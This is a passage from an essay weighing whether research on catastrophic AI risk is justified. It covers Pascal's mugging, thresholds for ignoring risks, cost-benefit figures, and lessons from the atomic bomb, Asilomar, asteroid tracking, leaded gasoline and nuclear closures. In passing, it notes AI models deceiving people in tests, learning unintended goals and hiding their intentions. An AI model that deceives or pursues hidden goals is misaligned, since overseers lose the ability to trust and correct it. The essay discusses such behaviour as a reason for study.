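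Nobody has found a good threshold below which to ignore a risk, either. Anders Sandberg, whose blog also carries *Don't Worry*, considers ignoring any risk of the world's destruction below 1 in 10 billion, since it would kill less than one person on average. But extinction could also prevent more than 10^46 future lives, and counting those would lower the threshold to 10^−46. People would then have to investigate an enormous number of far-fetched dangers. Sandberg cites Martin Peterson, the critic of the precautionary principle, who argues that the threshold will always be vague. It can't just be a fixed low probability or the level of natural risks. A vague threshold is tolerable, though, because it causes trouble only for dangers near it.

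### Sandberg's demons

It can be hard to tell whether a danger is probable enough to guard against. Sandberg asks whether somebody might end the world by summoning an army of demons. An unbeliever would give this a negligible probability. But many people believe in dangerous demons, and the unbeliever might be wrong, so it seems reasonable for the unbeliever to move slightly toward the believers' view. Moving 1% of the way toward people who are certain raises the probability to about 1%, which is far too high to ignore. The same reasoning would then apply to conspiracy theories.

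Sandberg proposes investigating dangers roughly in proportion to their estimated probability, and stopping when the answer is clear. Investigating the danger of summoning demons, for example, wouldn't take long. Few religious people think that humans could end the world this way, because they expect God or fate to decide when it ends. If summoning worked, there should also be smaller incidents, and somebody would have filmed one. For the many odd risks that remain, he suggests working backward from the ways the world could end to what would have to happen first. This can rule out whole groups of imaginary dangers at once.

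So the argument may justify briefly researching whether demons are a threat, but not a permanent institute to study them. By the same standard, the case for studying AI risk is much stronger, because many of the people who know most about AI think a catastrophe is possible, and researchers can study smaller incidents, such as models deceiving people in tests.

### When opposite possibilities cancel

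Another reply to the mugger is that refusing might be just as likely as paying to bring an enormous reward, since a different magician might reward people who keep their wallets. Suppose an act has a probability *p* of causing an enormous gain *G* and a probability *q* of causing an equally large loss. These two possibilities add (*p* − *q*)*G* to the act's expected value. If there is no reason to think either more likely, *p* equals *q* and they cancel, as with the pencil that might destroy the world whether or not anyone drops it.

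*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* updates the dialogue so that the mugger is a stranger in a pub who wants Pascal to buy him a pint. This mugger doesn't need magic, because there is a minuscule probability that everyday actions could affect the future of humanity. Here too, Pascal can reply that buying the pint might just as easily do harm.

But the two possibilities must cancel almost exactly. If *G* is 10^46 lives, a difference of only 10^−40 between *p* and *q* is worth a million lives. Pascal's best defense is that he has no evidence about which probability is larger, so it could equally well be either.

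A known mechanism supplies that evidence. Astronomers who track asteroids might find one in time to deflect it, and nobody has a comparable reason to think that telescopes attract asteroids. There is also a known way for AI to go wrong, since developers have seen systems learn goals that nobody intended, and this breaks the tie between "AI might destroy us" and "not building AI might destroy us". (The second possibility doesn't vanish. AI might prevent a pandemic, for example, and people can compare the evidence for each.)

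Research on AI also needs a plausible way to reduce the risk, and some of it could backfire. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected in 2015 that work on AI safety is often AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers that other kinds of work, such as forecasting and informing politicians, are less likely to do so. This is a reason to choose projects carefully, since one that speeds up dangerous systems as much as it protects people from them has no net benefit.

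### Is the case for AI research a mugging?

Matthews's best-known complaint was that the argument for AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. People at a conference of effective altruists had told him that reducing the risk was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. He replied that nobody could tell whether a project's chance of success was 10^−15 or 10^−50. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has also described the case for worrying about AI as Pascalian.

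Matthews was right about the argument he had heard. Its conclusion depends on which of those two numbers is correct, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell them apart. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends treating some tiny probabilities as zero for similar reasons, which concern evidence rather than how much people should care about unlikely outcomes.

But he also needed to show that the chance of success was that small. The reply to him points out that his reasons, such as doubt about whether human-level AI was possible, supported uncertainty but not a probability close to 10^−15. Price briefly answers the mugging objection by saying that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is true of most of the expert estimates, however unreliable they are.

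But Price's answer covers only the probability of a catastrophe. A commenter on the reply to Matthews was fairly willing to believe that superintelligence would be bad for humanity, but saw much less evidence that anyone could change the outcome. The probability that a project prevents a catastrophe is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the share of that probability the project removes, so it can be tiny even when the danger is large.

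The $10 billion research program breaks even if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At that break-even point, if each dollar does the same amount of good, a $1,000 donation has about a 1 in 650 billion chance of preventing it.

The donor's chance is small because the donation is one ten-millionth of a large project, but the project as a whole has a reasonable chance of mattering, so this isn't a Pascal's mugging. Elections work the same way. Rob Wiblin, who spoke at the conference Matthews attended, put the chance that a campaign volunteer swings an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. If every volunteer or donor rounded such a chance down to zero, nobody would contribute, even to a clearly worthwhile project. Someone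 who wants to ignore small probabilities should therefore apply that rule to the whole project's chance of mattering, rather than to each person's contribution.

The donation could still be a poor choice. In a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people, a 1 in 650 billion chance of prevention would save 1/130 of a life on average, or one life for every $130,000. Wilkinson cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that malaria nets save a young child's life for about $3,710. On these figures, nets save about 35 times as many lives per dollar. A government that spends millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens can have good reason to fund AI research even at a price that is too high for a donor. To choose the research over nets, the donor would need to believe that the risk is higher, that the research is more effective, or that future generations matter a great deal.

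### Thorstad on the size of the stakes

Many advocates believe that future generations count for a great deal, and the largest estimates of what is at stake depend on this belief. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges these estimates in *High risk, low reward* (2023), arguing that people who think extinction is very likely should also expect humanity's future to be short, which makes saving it less valuable.

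To see why, suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. If it survives this century, it will last 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. With a risk of 20% a century, that is five centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk lowers it by 2 percentage points, so the expected gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. With a risk of 0.1%, humanity would last 1,000 centuries, but removing a tenth of the risk lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. In this simple model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

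Advocates can claim an astronomical benefit only if they assume that the danger will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there, or that each future century will be far more valuable than this one. People who expect well-controlled AI to protect humanity from most other dangers may accept the first assumption, but it needs evidence of its own.

Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for doing some research much less than it weakens the claim that reducing extinction risk matters more than anything else. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only people alive in the next decade, so it would hardly change if humanity's future were short. His criticism even makes the precautionary argument easier to defend. If the stakes are closer to eight billion lives than to 10^46, *L* is much smaller, and Price's bar doesn't fall low enough for every imaginable disaster to clear it.

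### Where no special theory is needed

The table shows how much it would be worth paying to remove 1.5% of a catastrophic risk, scaled from the break-even figure of $10 billion for a risk of 1 in 1,000. It uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation of American lives and leaves out distant generations.

| Probability of catastrophe over the decade | Most that removing 1.5% of it is worth |
|---|---|
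| 1 in 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion (Pascal's figure for the mugger) | A tenth of a cent |

If the probability of catastrophe is at least about 1 in 100,000, the argument doesn't depend on a contested decision theory. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a serious research budget if the research works well enough. A person who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million can also accept the argument, because the $10 billion program's chance of preventing a catastrophe is well above that threshold. If the risk is only 1 in 100,000, though, the research would have to remove at least a tenth of it to meet the threshold. Timid theories can support the research too, unless they cap the value of outcomes so low that eight billion deaths hardly count.

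If the probability of a disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, the argument justifies paying for only a few researchers, and the conclusion starts to depend on how small a risk someone is willing to ignore. Far below that, only the lives of distant generations can justify a large program, and the argument depends on fanaticism and on the assumptions that Thorstad disputes. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI, about 1 in 2,000 a decade, is well within the range where the argument avoids these problems, but Vasco Grilo's guess of 1 in 10 million for human extinction is outside it.

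## What did study and restriction achieve for earlier technologies?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify research on AI risk only if the research does some good. Earlier technologies offer some evidence about whether research and restriction help. Scientists have investigated several possible catastrophes before they could happen, and governments have banned some technologies and left others alone. These cases are few, and people remember them because the stakes were high, so they can't show how often precautions succeed. They are more useful for learning what makes a precaution work.

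### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, where Edward Teller warned that the explosion might set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb heated it enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might make nearby nitrogen fuse too and spread the reaction around the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb's design, went to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. The two concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out the danger.

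The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a figure and called ignition "simply impossible". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* argues that Compton probably did set the limit, because he lived for three more years and never disputed Buck's account, which is weak evidence but the best available. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk at that limit meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

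Bethe's version fits the surviving calculation better. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote it up in 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602, which contains no probability of disaster. It compares how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy, because a nuclear fire can spread only if the heating is faster. The air loses energy when hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming a very high rate and the largest plausible release of energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at the hottest temperatures they considered, which were far beyond what any bomb then planned could produce. In the summary quoted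 in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started".

But they wrote this a year after the first nuclear test. The scientists who went ahead with that test in July 1945 had Bethe's estimates and earlier versions of the argument, but no measurements of how nitrogen fuses. Even the 1946 report ended with a distant possibility that the air might burn in some other way, and a call for more work. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed. (For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the data mattered.) In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require them to contain 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy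 form of hydrogen, and would take a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

Study eventually settled the question, but the decision came before the best evidence. Assuming the worst protected the physicists against missing data, but it would not have helped if they had left out a reaction, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did in 1954.

### Asilomar

Thirty years later, biologists faced a similar worry but had no theory that could settle it. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into live bacteria, but other scientists persuaded him not to because the bacteria might escape. In 1974 a committee he chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA,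 which is DNA combined from different organisms. They did, although many disagreed.

The following year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume under strict rules, but that experiments with the most dangerous organisms and with genes for toxins should be forbidden. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, then made the rules a condition of its grants. As experiments proved mostly safe over the next few decades, officials relaxed many of the rules. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that the group had "overestimated the risks", but that it had no data at the time and caution had been sensible.

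Asilomar produced a restriction that people could lift when the evidence changed. The pause delayed biologists' work by some months, and later experiments under the rules provided the missing data. Nobody can credit Asilomar with preventing a disaster, since the danger seems to have been small. The pause held because relatively few laboratories had the technique, most relied on public money, and little commercial money was at stake yet. The signatories of the 2023 letter on AI asked for a pause of similar length in a field with none of these conditions, and did not get it.

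Efforts to restrict radio messages to possible alien civilizations were less successful. Critics feared the messages would attract hostile attention and asked for a conference before anyone sent more. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send messages, but the academy never adopted it. Later conferences ended without agreement, and enthusiasts were still transmitting in 2017. No experiment could show how aliens would respond, and nobody had the authority to make the senders wait.

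### Counting asteroids

The search for asteroids is the clearest example of what study can do about a threat to the whole world, though asteroids are not a technology. In 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars larger than the Earth. Four years later Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometer wide, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, roughly 20% of the total, according to Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 and estimates that about 50 remain, so astronomers have found about 95%. They estimate how many are missing from how often their searches pick up asteroids they already know about, since more repeats mean fewer left to find.

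The search could not change whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but it has shown that none of the large ones found so far has a significant chance of doing so in the next century. The undiscovered share has fallen from 80% to about 5%, so the chance that a large one will take everyone by surprise is about a fifteenth of what it was.

Progress has been slower with asteroids at least 140 meters wide, which could devastate a region. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of them by 2020. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The program that funds the search had a budget of $41 million that year. NASA is also building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to reach the 90% target. Its expected cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, partly because a funding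 shortage delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began a ten-year survey in June 2026, should help sooner. Astronomers expect it to raise the known share to about 70%, according to The Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*.

### The asteroid that might have hit

The system had its first serious test when a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. On January 27, 2025, three independent centers calculated that its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations. Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* says the chance peaked at 3.1%, the highest anyone had calculated for an asteroid of that size or larger. The chance fell almost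 to zero in February.

The rise was an expected result of better measurements, although it looked alarming. If an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long, and the Earth lies somewhere on that line, the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If later observations shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. This should happen to about 97% of the asteroids that reach 3%.

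2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. The asteroid had become so faint that only the James Webb Space Telescope could see it. Astronomers used Webb to photograph it in February 2026 and ruled out a lunar impact as well. According to NASA, they would otherwise have had to wait until 2028. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates that the asteroid is about 61 meters wide and reports that it can't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

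Study was enough here because its findings were reassuring, but a threatening asteroid would have been much harder to deal with. NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022 and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 32 minutes, but an asteroid ten times as wide would need about 1,000 such collisions for the same tiny push. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no means of deflecting an asteroid was ready for use. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* reports that the agency's planetary defense office had one full-time federal employee, and that NASA had planned no search or deflection missions after NEO Surveyor.

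### Warnings that came early and action that came late

The worst results came when people had warnings and did little. The European Environment Agency collected such cases in two volumes, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, but scientists already had plausible evidence in 1965 that it caused mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. According to a Dutch estimate cited in the 2001 volume, a ban in 1965 would have saved about 34,000 lives and €19 billion.

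Leaded gasoline is a more troubling case for anyone who recommends research, because officials did order a study. After refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, the US Surgeon General called a conference and manufacturers suspended sales. A committee spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended that research continue. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, most of the research came from scientists paid by the lead and car industries, above all Robert Kehoe, who held that critics should first prove harm. Lead damages children's brains at levels far too low to make a garage worker ill. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

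These cases have the same weakness as the stories about Rutherford and Newcomb, because the agency chose warnings that had turned out to be right. It tried to correct for this in the 2013 volume, in which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms. They gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. A case counted as genuine only if officials had taken action against a supposed danger that later proved to be minor or nonexistent. Four cases passed:

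- the American mass vaccination of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, which causes tumors in rats by a process that doesn't occur in people;
- restrictions on irradiated food;
- measures against a corn blight that people expected to return in 1971.

Hansen and Tickner rejected the other 84 for various reasons. Some of the risks were real, some were still uncertain, and officials had never regulated others. Their count is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary, because the 88 cases came from a list of complaints rather than a list of precautions. Leaving uncertain cases out of the count of false alarms also favors precaution, since some of them may turn out to be false alarms.

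Their criteria also exclude cases in which a precaution against a real danger created another danger, so a restriction can be a serious mistake without counting as a false alarm.

### Closing nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the best-studied example. After a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors over the next year or so. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and decided to close the rest. Both countries were responding to a real risk, since radiation is dangerous and a meltdown had just happened.

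In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated how many people died because Japan shut down nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. By comparing regions where prices rose by different amounts, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Their data covered 21 cities with 28% of the population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country was affected equally. They put the deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima at about 1,200 and expected far fewer from radiation.

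In Germany the main harm came from air pollution. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data to model which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal had replaced much of the lost output, and estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They estimated the total cost at $12 billion a year, but lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion in a later version of the paper. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) estimated that if both countries had cut coal instead of nuclear power, air pollution would have caused 28,000 fewer deaths between 2011 and 2017.

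These figures are estimates from models, and nobody can identify the individual victims. They also omit any accidents the closures prevented, but a rough calculation suggests that including those would not justify the German decision. If a major accident would kill 10,000 people, closing the plants would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the chance of such an accident were above 11% a year. By 2011, the world had seen two major accidents in about 15,000 years of reactor operation, which suggests a chance of about 0.2% a year for Germany's 17 reactors. Evacuations and ruined land would add to the harm from an accident, but hardly enough to close a gap that large.

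The German government compared nuclear power with a safe alternative, but for many years the practical alternative was coal. Anyone who proposes restricting AI also has to ask what would replace it. Reckless developers, for instance, might carry on after careful ones stopped.

### Genetically modified crops

The dispute over genetically modified crops is harder to judge. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow hardly any. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence and found no sign that eating the approved crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that adopting the crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, although results varied widely between crops and countries.

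The most serious accusation concerns golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A and might prevent blindness and death in poor children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India lost 1.4 million years of healthy life in about a decade because approval was delayed. That figure assumes the rice was ready and that people would have eaten it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone argues that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice, so opponents of the crop were not the main cause of the delay.

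Reassuring evidence can fail to change policy, just as alarming evidence can. Research established about as well as it could whether approved genetically modified crops are safe to eat. It did little to end the dispute over them, partly because opponents also objected to patents, weedkillers and corporate control of farming.

### When is study enough?

Study seems to have worked when researchers could calculate or measure the danger, the answer came in time, and somebody could act on it. The last two conditions also appeared in the earlier arithmetic on the value of information.

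| Case | Could researchers calculate or measure the danger? | Was there time? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Largely, though key measurements came later | Three years before the first test | The leaders of the bomb project |
| Recombinant DNA | Only after more experiments | Yes, because biologists paused | Biologists and the agency that funded them |
| Asteroids | Yes, very precisely | Usually years or decades | Space agencies, with no deflection system ready |
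| Leaded gasoline | Yes, but industry paid for most of the research | No, since it was already on sale | Governments, which waited for proof |
| Messages to aliens | No | Nobody knows | Nobody with authority over the senders |

Study can also succeed by leading to restrictions. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The ozone layer is now recovering because production fell. It helped that the mechanism was clear, the damage was slow, and the few companies making the gases could switch to substitutes.

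AI shares some features with several of these cases. Researchers can measure parts of the danger, such as how often a system deceives people in a test, but they have no equivalent of the nitrogen calculation for a superintelligence. Like the biologists of 1974, they have to learn by experiment. The companies that could act on bad news also stand to lose a great deal of money by doing so, as the makers of leaded gasoline did, whereas no company had a financial reason to dispute astronomers' measurements of asteroids.

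### "More research is needed"

The history of leaded gasoline shows how a call for research can become a way of doing nothing. The tobacco industry used such calls deliberately. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts that the heads of several American cigarette companies met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence on smoking instead of directly attacking the evidence against it. Other industries later copied them. Casper and colleagues warn that calls for research can also become a way of avoiding action in AI policy.

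But Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies draw attention to future catastrophes instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. He says this makes problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they build. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction, praised voluntary rules moments later, and later supported weakening the AI Act.

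These events show that politicians can talk about extinction and still regulate lightly, but not that the talk caused the light regulation. Kayser-Bril presents his account of the companies' motives as a guess, and many people who warn of catastrophe have no product to protect. Still, his suspicion is a good reason not to let companies alone decide what to study or when there is enough evidence.

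The best protection against endless research is to decide beforehand which result will lead to which action. The asteroid network, for example, must issue a warning when an object more than about 10 meters wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, as Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) explains. Compton's limit of three in a million, if he really chose it in advance, served the same purpose. Adrian Kent, the critic of the collider reports, wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help set the acceptable risk long before it began. A government could similarly announce that if an AI system shows a certain dangerous ability in an independent test, its developer may not release it until specified safeguards are in place. The rule should also cover what happens while test results are inconclusive, because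 otherwise the decision will be delayed by default.

### Can study do harm?

Kayser-Bril also complains that worrying about future catastrophes takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, using experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who were shown headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is reassuring about the public, but the experiments did not test whether the two concerns compete for legislators' limited time or research agencies' limited budgets, where the competition could be more real.

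Dylan Matthews's worry that safety research might speed up AI has a precedent in nuclear physics. Wiescher and Langanke write that the Oak Ridge scientists who helped show that the air would not burn also measured the fusion of deuterium and tritium, and that their results were meant to help Teller plan the hydrogen bomb. A comparable case in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI safer, and it then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, argued in 2023 that it had sped up progress only modestly and that the work was worthwhile.

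Sometimes an experiment creates the thing people fear. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, to learn whether such a virus might start a human pandemic. The United States stopped funding such work in 2014 and allowed it again, with extra review, in 2017. Studying AI risk rarely requires anything so dangerous. Projects range from tests that reveal whether a system hides its intentions, which give developers little help in building a stronger one, to better training methods, which may help them a great deal.
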